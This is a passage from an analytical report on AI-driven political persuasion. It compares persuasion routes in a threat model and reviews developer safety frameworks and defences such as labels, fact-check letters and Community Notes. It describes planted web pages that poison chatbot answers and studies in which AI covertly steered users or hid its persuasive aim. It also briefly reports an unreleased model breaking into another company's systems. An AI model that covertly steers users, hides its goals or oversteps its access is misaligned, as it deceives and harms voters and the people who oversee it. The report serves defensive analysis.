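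The choice of questions explains much of the gap between the two audits. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards and for not publishing the full set. Ridl, a site that covers Russian politics, argues that the results are compatible because both suggest that propaganda does best on subjects that nobody else has covered.

But the questions can't explain the whole gap, because even if all 21 false answers in the smaller audit had come from NewsGuard's five questions, the rate for those questions would have been only 13 per cent. The two teams also tested different sets of chatbots and counted false answers differently. According to Alyukov and colleagues, NewsGuard did not properly separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that identified it as disinformation.

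In NewsGuard's regular tests, the rate of false claims by ten chatbots rose from 18 to 35 per cent in the year to August 2025, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). These tests ask about known falsehoods, so they measure how chatbots do on the hardest questions, not how often an ordinary user gets a false answer. If one political question in 50 touched on such a falsehood, a 35 per cent failure rate would affect 0.7 per cent of political answers.

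Audit results for ordinary election information vary just as widely. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides found basic errors at rates of up to 48 per cent. The non-profit States United found no factual errors from ChatGPT or Google's AI in its 2026 check, but ChatGPT left out the list of candidates in 88.9 per cent of answers about who was running for governor, an omission that an audit counting only errors would miss. Lee (2026) reports these results in a Korean article, *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, and argues that missing information is now a bigger problem than wrong information.

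### When one slant reaches every user

A planted page affects only the answers that draw on it, while a developer can affect all of a chatbot's answers at once by choosing its training text, its instructions and the sources it prioritizes. A large majority of American chatbot users use ChatGPT, so they rely at least partly on one company's choices.

About eight million Americans asked chatbots how to choose a candidate. If a consistent slant in the answers changed the vote of one in 100 of them, a rate made up for illustration, it would change about 80,000 votes. The slant would reach these people without posts, adverts or anyone relaying it, and most of them would have no reason to think anyone was campaigning.

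Experiments show that AI systems with hidden aims can influence their users. Wu and colleagues describe a study by Sabour and colleagues in which some participants got help from an AI that secretly steered them towards harmful options. These participants made significantly more bad decisions than people with a neutral assistant. Danry and colleagues found that misleading AI explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones. Neither study measured the effect of a political slant on votes, but both suggest that users may not notice a slant or correct for it.

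Researchers have also looked for slants in the chatbots people already use. During the 2024 American campaign, a team at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day and collected 16 million answers. The models were "sensitive to steering", and the traits they associated with each candidate shifted over time (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*). *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties* reports that chatbots are biased toward certain parties when users ask whom to vote for.

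Chatbots' answers can differ without the developer having slanted them. The Los Angeles voter got advice that suited a liberal Democrat because she had described herself as one. Adam Berinsky, who worked on the study of party leaders' cues, is now studying what chatbots tell different voters. His team told the New York Times that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

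Users can also leave a chatbot whose politics they dislike. Myers and Rosenbluth's *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* mentions Arya, a chatbot made by the far-right social media platform Gab. An openly partisan chatbot will presumably attract people who already agree with its politics. A slight slant in a popular, general-purpose chatbot is more worrying, because it would also reach people who came for help with recipes or spreadsheets.

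Nyhan and colleagues expect that governments can slant chatbots through the companies they control, but governments can also slant chatbots made by companies they don't control. When a government censors its press, it changes the text that every developer's model learns the country's language from. Waight, Yang and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that state control of the media influences language models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), which cites their work, argues that authoritarian control is also reflected in what models refuse to discuss.

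Language is therefore one place to look for such a slant. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested openly available models with Russian disinformation and describes the language of a question as an "ideological switch" in them. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, most Russian-language text on the web comes from inside Russia, where the law suppresses opposing views, so a model that learned from all of it would absorb the state's version of events even if nobody had tried to groom it.

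The developer of TildeOpen responded by filtering its Russian data by topic and removing sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. That seems sensible, but it also shows how much power a developer has. Another developer could use the same kind of filter to remove a government's critics, and users would struggle to tell from a single answer that something was missing.

### When chatbots correct false beliefs

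The same features that make a chatbot a useful relay for propaganda can help it correct false claims. It has the user's attention and can answer a particular objection at any hour. Among election users, 71 per cent checked something they had heard, which amounts to nearly 6 per cent of American adults, or about 15 million people.

Chatbots have done well at this in experiments. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Costello and colleagues in which a chatbot helped people reject conspiracy theories by responding to their own reasons for believing them. They also cite work by Schmitt and colleagues, whose participants checked facts much more accurately with AI help, and almost as well as journalists when the AI explained its reasoning. The audits were also encouraging, since 95 per cent of the answers Alyukov and colleagues collected did not support the false claim in the question.

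A chatbot that draws on a fixed set of sources can also help voters. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) tested one on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas before the 2024 election. People who used it rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased, were more likely to say they would vote, and felt warmer towards supporters of the other party. The results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the sources, and trust in a chatbot helps voters only if its sources are good.

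Chatbots need reliable material to correct false claims, and propaganda depends on that material being missing. Chatbots can argue well against old conspiracy theories partly because people have spent decades writing rebuttals. Checking a new claim may backfire. Alyukov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aslett and colleagues, which found that searching online to evaluate misinformation can make it seem more believable. If the council has published figures on shop closures, a resident who asks a chatbot about toll blight will probably see them. If it hasn't, checking the radio host's claim may lead her back to the group's chart.

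## Comparing the routes in a threat model

The group fighting the driving charge has five ways to get its claim about closed shops to residents. It can publish AI-written posts, invite residents to talk to its own chatbot, persuade the radio host to use the chart, pose as many local drivers, or plant a web page for general-purpose chatbots to find. A threat model describes who could do what, by which path and with what result. Writing one for each option makes them easier to compare. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly divides threats into the environment where a model operates, the source of the threat and the capability that makes it possible.

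The capability is easy to get. In the first of their two experiments, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots from four companies agreed to argue for the assigned side in every conversation. The routes differ much more in their likely actors and the obstacles those actors face. The warning signs in the last column are inferences from known cases and experiments, and nobody has tested how well they predict a successful campaign.

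| Route | Likely actor | Scarce resource | Evidence | Early warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited AI posts | Foreign operations, small campaign groups | Attention from people who don't already agree | Messages persuade paid readers, but most known operations reach few real ones | Real users outside the first community start to respond |
| Invited AI conversations | Campaigns with voters' phone numbers | People willing to talk | Large effects in experiments, but about one person in 100 accepts | Acceptance rises well above 1 per cent |
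| Relay by public figures | Parties, covert sponsors, anyone with a striking claim | A trusted person who agrees to pass it on | Strong for party cues, weaker for credibility | A prominent person repeats a claim that began on a new account |
| Imitation crowds | States and their contractors | Accounts that escape detection and pass for neighbours | One survey experiment, plus simulations | Many new accounts make one claim in different words within hours |
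| Chatbot answers | Outsiders who plant pages, developers, governments | For outsiders, a gap in reliable coverage; for developers, users' trust | Planted pages work on obscure questions, but their effect on votes is unknown | Several chatbots rely on the same recent page |

All of these actors have enough text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that getting content to people often costs more than generating it.

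An actor can also use several routes in sequence. The false accusation against James Talarico, for example, spread from a new account to larger ones and then to chatbots' answers. A route that persuades few people by itself may still matter if it leads to one that persuades many.

### A worked comparison

Suppose that the city has 200,000 adults and the council votes in five weeks. The table below applies the formula *N = R × t × e × d* to each route. It combines the last two factors into a lasting effect, *e × d*, because Chen, Kalla and colleagues measured that directly in their 2025 study: five weeks after a conversation, support for a policy was still 5 percentage points higher. The other inputs come from these sources:

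- Hackenburg and colleagues found that reading a message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, which suggests a lasting effect of 3.3 points on an attentive reader. The experts in the 2025 study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues gave a lowest estimate of 1 per cent and a median of 14 per cent for the share of an advert's survey effect that remains on YouTube. People can scroll past a post more easily than an unskippable advert, so 14 per cent is the high value for posts.
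- About one person in 100 accepted an invitation to talk, both in that study's Meta adverts and in Wisconsin. The lasting effect might be only 2.5 points among people who are harder to persuade than survey participants. It might be 7.5 points if newer models keep the 50 per cent advantage over a campaign video that Chen and colleagues measured immediately after the conversation.
- The election results of Chmel and colleagues work out at about 0.13 points per political video, which is the low value for one mention by the radio host. The high value gives the mention the same effect as a message that someone reads to the end.
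- Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian accounts and attitudes, so the low value for an imitation crowd is zero.
- Eight per cent of American adults ask chatbots about elections, according to Pew. Alyukov and colleagues found that 5 per cent of answers supported a false claim, while the figures of Guerra and colleagues imply that 22 per cent passed on planted content without a warning.

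| Route | Could be reached (*R*) | Take it in (*t*) | Lasting effect (*e × d*) | People changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited posts | 10,000 (guess) | 1–14% (guess) | 3.3 points (guess) | 3–47 |
| Invited conversations | 100,000 (guess) | 1% | 2.5–7.5 points (guess) | 25–75 |
| Radio host, if the host uses the chart | 90,000 (guess) | 50% (guess) | 0.13–3.3 points (guess) | 60–1,500 |
| Imitation crowd | 2,000 (guess) | 50% (guess) | 0–3.3 points (guess) | 0–33 |
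| Planted page in chatbot answers | 1,600 (guess) | 5–22% | 3.3–5 points (guess) | 3–18 |

For chatbots, *R* is the number of people who ask a relevant question, and *t* is the share of them who get the claim without a warning. The 1,600 people are those who ask about "toll blight" in the earlier example.

The host route changes more people over most of the range, but that row assumes the host agrees. No study has measured how often a well-known person takes up material that a stranger offers, and that rate can change the ranking. Inviting 100,000 residents to talk would change 50 people at the 5-point effect. If the host's mention would change 1,500, approaching the host changes more people on average when the chance of agreement is above one in 30. If the mention would change only 60, the chance has to be above five in six, and few campaigns could count on that.

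A few other inputs could also reorder the table:

- If posts kept 60 per cent of their survey effect, the highest answer any expert gave for adverts, they would change 200 people instead of 47 at most. That is more than the host's low estimate.
- If 30 residents in 100 accepted a conversation instead of one, conversations would match the host's high estimate. A better model wouldn't achieve this, but an assistant that people already use every day might.
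- If the developer of a popular chatbot slanted every answer about city politics, it would need neither a planted page nor a gap in coverage. The slant could reach all 16,000 residents who ask such questions, and a 5-point effect would change 800 of them. The 5 points are a guess, since they come from open attempts at persuasion.

The last possibility is close to Chen and colleagues' main worry. They warn that as people come to treat AI systems as authorities on politics, someone who gained control of a system could use it to run a mass persuasion campaign.

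### What AI adds to each route

The table counts everyone persuaded through each route, including people the same actor would have won over without AI. The ranking can differ considerably if only the additional people persuaded because of AI are counted.

Suppose the host has a 20 per cent chance of using an AI-made chart and a 15 per cent chance of using a hand-drawn one. Both figures are guesses. AI then adds five percentage points to the chance of a mention that would persuade between 60 and 1,500 people, so its expected contribution is between 3 and 75 people. Suppose also that the group's volunteers could have held 100 of the 1,000 conversations themselves, with the same effect. AI is then responsible for the other 900, which persuade about 23 to 68 people. The host may persuade far more residents than the chatbot does, but AI contributes about as much through either route.

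If a politician would have made the same claim without AI, the two probabilities are equal and AI's contribution is zero, even if the claim reaches a million people. AI might still have saved a speechwriter an hour. The Russian operation Storm-1516 is a similar case, since it had used a paid actor to accuse Tim Walz before it used deepfakes to accuse Talarico.

Weak actors have more to gain from AI than strong ones. Bengio and colleagues include an experiment with 8,221 participants that used real covert propaganda as the human benchmark. The human-written propaganda shifted opinion by 23 percentage points and the AI-written version by 21.2. A government with experienced propagandists would therefore gain speed and lower costs, but no extra persuasion per reader. A group with an audience but nobody who can write would gain nearly the whole 21 points. Convincing AI video could help such a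 group even more, because faking a witness or news broadcast used to require actors, equipment and editing skills.

The same reasoning applies to individuals who write to institutions. Another study that Bengio and colleagues cite estimated that AI-written complaints were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than human-written ones. The recipients already had to deal with complaints, so the complainants didn't need to find an audience, and better writing could make a difference.

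So far, AI accounts for a small part of the misleading material on social media. Bengio and colleagues put it at around 1 per cent of content flagged as misleading, and Drolsbach and colleagues found about 7 per cent in a sample of noted posts on X. But these counts probably miss some AI-written text, which is harder to recognise than a strange image, and they give a post with ten readers the same weight as one with ten million.

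### Cases that averages hide

An average across a whole city is a poor guide when a few people decide the outcome. Sixty people are only 0.03 per cent of the city's adults, but if they all switched sides in a referendum, they could reverse a margin of up to 119 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. On a closely divided council, changing one councillor's mind can matter more than changing 1,500 residents' minds, yet the formula would count the councillor as one person.

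Timing also matters. The table shows the effect that remains after five weeks, but in the first hours of a crisis people act on what they have just heard. The immediate effect in the 2025 study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues was about 13 points, over two and a half times the lasting one. A false report of a bomb at a polling station only has to be believed until the polls close. Reliable reports are also scarce early in a crisis, and it was at that stage that chatbots repeated the Talarico accusation.

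Weak local media can prolong this problem for months. The formula leaves out replies, and Talarico's former pupil could reply because fact-checkers phoned him. If the city has no working newspaper, there may be nobody to count the closed shops, challenge the host or publish the page a chatbot would need to correct the claim. The same chart could then persuade more people, for longer, than in a city with several reporters.

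The effect of a long relationship with one assistant is the hardest to estimate, because the experiments on political persuasion mostly tested one conversation with a chatbot the participant had never used before. According to Bengio and colleagues, people who use an AI system for longer and in more personal ways tend to be more easily persuaded by it. They add that companion apps have tens of millions of users, some of whom have become strongly emotionally dependent on them.

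As a rough calculation, suppose a user has one slanted conversation a month, each adds 13 points, and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect survives until the next. The total follows the same series as the waves of reshares and settles at 13 / (1 − 0.4), or about 22 points. If the conversations are daily, the same rate of decay leaves about 97 per cent each day, and the total comes to 13 / 0.03, or over 400 points, which is impossible because support can't rise by more than 100. The gains from repetition must therefore shrink, but the single-conversation experiments can't show whether that happens after two conversations or fifty. Until someone measures this, a small effect from one conversation is only weak evidence that daily use has a small effect.

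### How companies and official bodies treat persuasion

AI developers write their own threat models, and many publish safety frameworks that set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model needs at each level. These frameworks could cover effect per person, audience size and the chance that trusted people will pass the material on, but the tests behind them mostly measure effect per person.

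Google DeepMind's framework is the clearest example. It uses "critical capability levels", which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, describes as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. In September 2025, the company added a level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), this level applies to models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts".

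Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still lists manipulation as a misuse risk. In September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that Google had raised security levels for three types of capability. In October, Google was still assessing models against critical capability levels, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

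In March, Google DeepMind (2026) described its method for studying manipulation. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each participant to one of three conditions: a baseline without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. Afterwards, they measure attitudes again and give participants a chance to act. The results cover efficacy (whether the model changes people's minds) and propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics).

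This is a sound way to estimate *e*, and measuring behaviour as well as attitudes improves on many academic studies. But the researchers supply the audience, so the test doesn't measure how many people would choose to talk to the model. A model with an unchanged score could become much more influential if Google put it into search results. Google presumably knows how many people see its AI summaries, so it could add reach to its assessment more easily than an outside researcher.

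Shanghai AI Lab's framework has the same gap, although its threat model includes the deployment environment. Its tests measure persuasion by how far a dialogue shifts the opinions of people or other models. On that basis, the lab put most of the models it tested in July 2025 in its yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. A yellow-zone model may be persuasive, but the rating doesn't show whether anyone could get it an audience.

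OpenAI has moved away from testing persuasion before release. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. Version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three tracked categories, and persuasion isn't one of them. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations into misuse. Some critics objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

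Version 2 still applied in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used the framework to classify a new model. OpenAI is replacing it for reasons other than persuasion. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI made this decision in August, after one unreleased model broke into another company's systems and Astra approached the critical threshold for cyber capability.

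OpenAI does address persuasion in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework defines harmful manipulation to include influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, which is closer to the whole process of mass persuasion than Google's test is. But it sets three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and none for manipulation. The only numbers in its definition of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and a campaign that swung an election might not reach either threshold.

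OpenAI argues that monitoring after release addresses influence operations better than testing a model beforehand. This argument has some merit, since no test before release could predict whether a radio host will like a chart. Monitoring could reveal that one customer is generating 50,000 posts about a driving charge, and investigators could then check whether anybody shared them. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' investigations have found little evidence of wide sharing, so these investigations already consider reach to some extent. However, OpenAI can't see what operators produce with another company's model or one they run themselves. It also hasn't published a level of reach, relay or effect per person at which it would restrict a model.

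The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess. Its definition covers the targeting of both large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, which would include a councillor with the deciding vote. But the Code doesn't prescribe a way to measure either risk, and developers largely define their own risk tiers. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to satisfy the Code, but still describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory.

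The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no thresholds because it reviews evidence and does not recommend policies. Its main table on manipulation lists effects per person from seven experiments. The surrounding text discusses what these experiments leave out, including the cost of distribution, competing messages and the more serious consequences of being wrong in real life. Bengio and colleagues also call for research on AI systems that distribute content, such as those that run social media feeds. A framework that included reach would need data on how these systems distribute content, much of which belongs to the platforms rather than the companies that build the models.

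## Which defences work at which point

Safety frameworks mostly deal with how persuasive a model is, but to reach a large audience an AI-made claim has to pass several other points where somebody could stop it. The city council could warn residents about the group's chatbot, tell the radio host what is wrong with the chart, report the fake accounts to a platform, or publish figures on shop closures for general-purpose chatbots to find. Researchers have tested some of these defences in randomised trials and others hardly at all.

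### Labels and warnings for the person exposed

Lawmakers have mostly favoured labels. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Labels cost little, and people may want the information for its own sake, but labels don't seem to make AI messages less persuasive.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and didn't mention an author to the rest. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed that by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of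 just under two points. It also didn't significantly change how accurate readers thought the message was or whether they would share it. The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so the study doesn't show whether a label would help people reject a false one.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared labels in conversation with a fuller disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot behaved the same way for everyone, and only the notice on the screen differed.

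| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the AI | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label may have failed here because it told people what they already knew. At least 98 per cent of participants in every group, even the unlabelled one, recognised that they had talked with an AI. That can't explain the result for written messages, since only 31 per cent of Gallegos and colleagues' unlabelled readers thought an AI was the author. A better explanation is that people judge a reasoned argument by its content, whoever wrote it. But learning that the writer was told to argue for one side gives them a reason to wonder what the argument leaves out.

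A warning can make a chatbot less persuasive without revealing which side the chatbot will take. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's views by 48 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no detectable difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's general trust in generative AI.

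In points, however, the warning had a much smaller effect than the British disclosure, 2.1 compared with 6.8. The American conversations moved people less to begin with, and the British notice was unusually alarming because it quoted the chatbot's instructions, including an order to conceal its persuasive goal. A real campaign could drop that order and write a blander notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effects of disclosing the purpose, the method and the concealment.

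Both trials also gave the notice immediately before a conversation that participants had agreed to have. People who see the same notice every week may stop reading it. Others might read it and refuse to talk, which neither trial could measure. If a notice halved the effect of the driving-charge group's invited conversations, those conversations would change 13 to 38 people instead of 25 to 75, before counting anyone who declined to talk because of the notice.

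Requiring disclosure would add almost nothing to a campaign's costs, but it depends on the campaign telling the truth. A texting company that works for American candidates would probably comply, while Storm-1516 would not. A general warning doesn't need the persuader's cooperation, since a school, a phone company or a chatbot maker could give it. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, so disclosure might also reduce goodwill toward honest campaigns, such as a health department using a chatbot to encourage vaccination.

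### Removing accounts that spread falsehoods

Warnings to individuals don't protect the radio host's listeners, who won't see a notice about the chart's origin. The most drastic defence against people who relay content is to take away their audience. Twitter did this on 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, when it suspended President Donald Trump and about 70,000 associated accounts.

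Twitter users who had followed the suspended accounts tended to share less misinformation after the suspensions, according to a 2024 study by McCabe and colleagues cited in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025). The benefit therefore seems to have extended beyond the loss of the suspended accounts' own posts, as we would expect given that false news is concentrated among a few superspreaders. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* also found a sharp fall in content from the community that included Trump's account, although part of that fall was automatic, because suspended accounts can't post.

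Twitter did not choose the accounts at random, and the suspensions came in the same fortnight as a riot and a change of president. Some followers might have shared less misinformation anyway once the election dispute ended. Buntain and Snegovaya tried to allow for such events by comparing 1,778 Twitter accounts with similar accounts on Reddit. The Twitter users' news sharing became more extreme straight after the suspensions, then moved gradually back towards the centre over the following year. The Reddit users showed no such long-term trend.

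By April 2022, a quarter of the Twitter accounts were no longer active, and conservatives' accounts were significantly more likely to be inactive. Some of these users may have moved to platforms with fewer rules. Buntain and Snegovaya cite studies in which people who made such a move saw more radical content and became more toxic. Removal could therefore reduce the number of people who see a falsehood while making its remaining audience more committed.

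The harm to free expression is harder to measure. Suspending a politician blocks their true statements as well as their false ones, and voters lose an easy way to hear from someone who may be on their ballot. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* calls removing superspreaders a straightforward strategy but advises caution with public figures for these reasons. It also questions whether cutting the supply of falsehoods would end the distrust that makes people want them.

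Platforms also face accusations of partisan enforcement. If one party's supporters share more false news, even a neutral rule will affect them more, and they will see bias. Platforms can reduce this problem by acting on conduct they can judge without ruling on anyone's opinions, such as impersonating a real person, running hundreds of accounts under false names or concealing a payment. Such rules would cover the fake pupil who accused James Talarico, but not a senator who sincerely repeats a false rumour. Leaving the senator's post up is probably right, since his opponents can answer him in public.

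Even in a clear case, enforcement depends on the platform's willingness to act. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that identified more than 190 fabricated stories. One X account with over 630,000 followers had published almost 60 items. X banned the account after Bloomberg asked about it, then reinstated it a week later without explanation.

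### Making relayers more careful

Reminding politicians that fact-checkers are watching is easier than removing the politicians, and it silences nobody. Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, tested such reminders on 1,169 state legislators in nine American states before the 2012 election. A third got three mailings warning that a bad rating from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact could damage their reputation and chances of re-election. The others got either letters that described a study of campaign accuracy without mentioning fact-checking, or no letters at all.

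Reason's *Does Correcting Politicians Make Them More Truthful?* reports that PolitiFact or the press questioned the accuracy of 1.0 per cent of the legislators who got the warnings and 2.7 per cent of the rest. That is a reduction of nearly two-thirds, but it rests on only 4 challenged legislators in the first group and 21 in the second. The campaign had to send warnings to about 60 legislators to prevent one public challenge. That is still very cheap, even though it took about 350 letters because each mailing went to two addresses.

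The study measured public criticism, so it can't show how many false statements the letters prevented. Some legislators may have just said less. The threat also has to be credible. Nyhan and Reifler chose states where PolitiFact had a local partner, but fact-checking has since lost support, and Meta dismantled its own programme in 2025. Nyhan and Reifler also expected state legislators to be more sensitive than members of Congress, because one bad rating is a smaller part of the coverage a member of Congress gets.

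Letters like these are least likely to work on a leader who knows a claim is false and expects supporters to reward it. A warning gives such a leader no new information, and a bad rating from a distrusted fact-checker may even be useful to them. It makes more sense to focus on the people around them. Journalists can decide not to repeat the claim, and politicians from the leader's own party can contradict it. Followers can also accept a correction and still support the leader. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that arguments persuaded people about as much when their party's leader disagreed as when the leader's view wasn't mentioned, so a correction should undo some of the claim's effect even if the leader never retracts it.

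The equivalent measure for influencers is to require them to disclose who pays them. EU law already requires political adverts to identify themselves and name their sponsors. No published trial seems to have tested disclosure of political payments to creators, so the case for it is inferred from the chatbot experiments and from research on sponsored posts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier work in which disclosure changed people's responses only when the intent to persuade was not already obvious. Disclosure would therefore probably matter more for a food blogger who suddenly worries about a driving charge than for a party spokesman.

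Enforcement is the main obstacle for disclosure rules. *Tracking the AI takeover of Community Notes* (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2026) describes an investigation of more than half a dozen campaigns that hired young creators to mass-produce adverts disguised as ordinary posts. The investigation found widespread violations of TikTok's rules on branded content and probable violations of American rules on endorsements. If commercial advertisers ignore disclosure rules this often, a covert political sponsor has little to fear from them. The rules may still deter creators, who have a reputation and an income to lose.

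Direct alerts are the least intrusive option. The council could ring the radio host, explain that the chart has no reliable source and offer the real figures. France does something similar nationally. NewsGuard (2026) reports that before the March 2026 municipal elections, VIGINUM issued a guide to help local politicians recognise campaigns such as Storm-1516's. By contrast, the US government has dismantled the units that used to issue such warnings, according to Big Take's *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg podcast.

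No trial seems to have tested whether an alert stops a journalist or candidate from repeating a particular falsehood. The closest evidence is a field experiment on American political reporters, Graves, Nyhan and Reifler's *Understanding innovations in journalistic practice*. Messages about the professional prestige of fact-checking increased the amount of it that reporters published, while messages about audience demand had less effect. So inexpensive messages can change what reporters publish, at least when they appeal to professional pride. Alerts can backfire, though, by introducing a rumour to people who hadn't heard it, and reporters who get ten a day will soon ignore them.

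### Slowing the spread on platforms

Platforms can also make sharing slightly harder, for example by asking users whether they have read an article before they repost it. The earlier formula for total reshares, *S / (1 − R)*, gives an idea of the possible effect. Suppose a prompt makes everyone 10 per cent less willing to share, so that both the first wave of reshares, *S*, and the number that each reshare leads to, *R*, fall by a tenth.

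| *R* before the prompt | Total reshares before, if *S* = 100 | Total after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 104 | 93 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 164 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 474 | 53% |

Friction should therefore be most effective against rumours that people eagerly pass on to each other, and least effective against a broadcast by someone famous. It costs little, and nobody has to judge what is true. But it would also slow true warnings that people want to share, and the 10 per cent figure is assumed rather than measured.

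Finding coordinated accounts is a better defence against crowds of fake accounts. In August 2026, X said it had uncovered about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). Only 200 of them were posting in ways that could manipulate American debate about AI and energy. The total shows that X can find fake accounts in bulk, but without knowing how many people had seen their posts, nobody can tell how much persuasion the discovery prevented. As AI makes each account's writing more distinctive, platforms will have to rely more on how accounts behave, and they will probably suspend some real people who happen to post in similar patterns.

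X's main defence against false claims is Community Notes, which need approval from raters with different views. They work fairly well once they appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites one study in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. In another study it cites, notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 per cent on average and doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. Research on COVID-19 notes found 97 per cent of them entirely accurate.

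Most proposed notes never appear, however, and the rest are slow. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that 91 per cent of posts with a proposed note never got one that raters accepted. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median wait of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note, and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. The first fake videos of Talarico got most of their known views within 24 hours.

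The record on Storm-1516 is only a little better. According to Big Take, notes appeared on fewer than 20 per cent of the nearly 200 fakes that Bloomberg's reporters identified. If a note cuts later reposts by 46 per cent, notes on a fifth of the fakes would prevent about 9 per cent of reposts overall, even if each note appeared the moment somebody posted the fake. (The figure would be higher if the most popular fakes were the ones with notes.)

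X has tried to speed up Community Notes with AI. It has let automated accounts draft notes since 2025, and in February 2026 it introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok writes a draft that human contributors improve, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that 27 AI accounts had enrolled by March 2026. On average, raters accept AI writers' notes more often than human writers'. AI could remove much of the ten-hour wait for a first draft, but raters still have to agree on the note.

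X's Community Notes failed to display a correction to a false claim about the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026. Because of a one-minute lag in a results feed, a screenshot seemed to show that the conservative candidate, Spencer Pratt, had received none of 24,000 new votes. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that made the claim and together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked it, using sources such as the county's official results, but X displayed none of them because raters deadlocked along party lines. One early AI draft checked whether the screenshot was real instead of whether the claim was true.

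The rule that protects Community Notes from partisan control also lets a determined faction block a correction. DiResta thinks the system works well on scams, AI-generated images and other claims that no party wants to defend. It may therefore work better against a crude deepfake than against a misleading chart about a divisive local tax.

The same case suggests that if the public knows who pays a creator, it can also press the payer to make the creator stop. Some of the accounts spreading the rumour belonged to influencers whom prediction markets, where people bet on events, had paid to post about the election. One of these companies, Kalshi, eventually asked its influencers to delete posts that cast doubt on the result.

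### Chatbot answers about new claims

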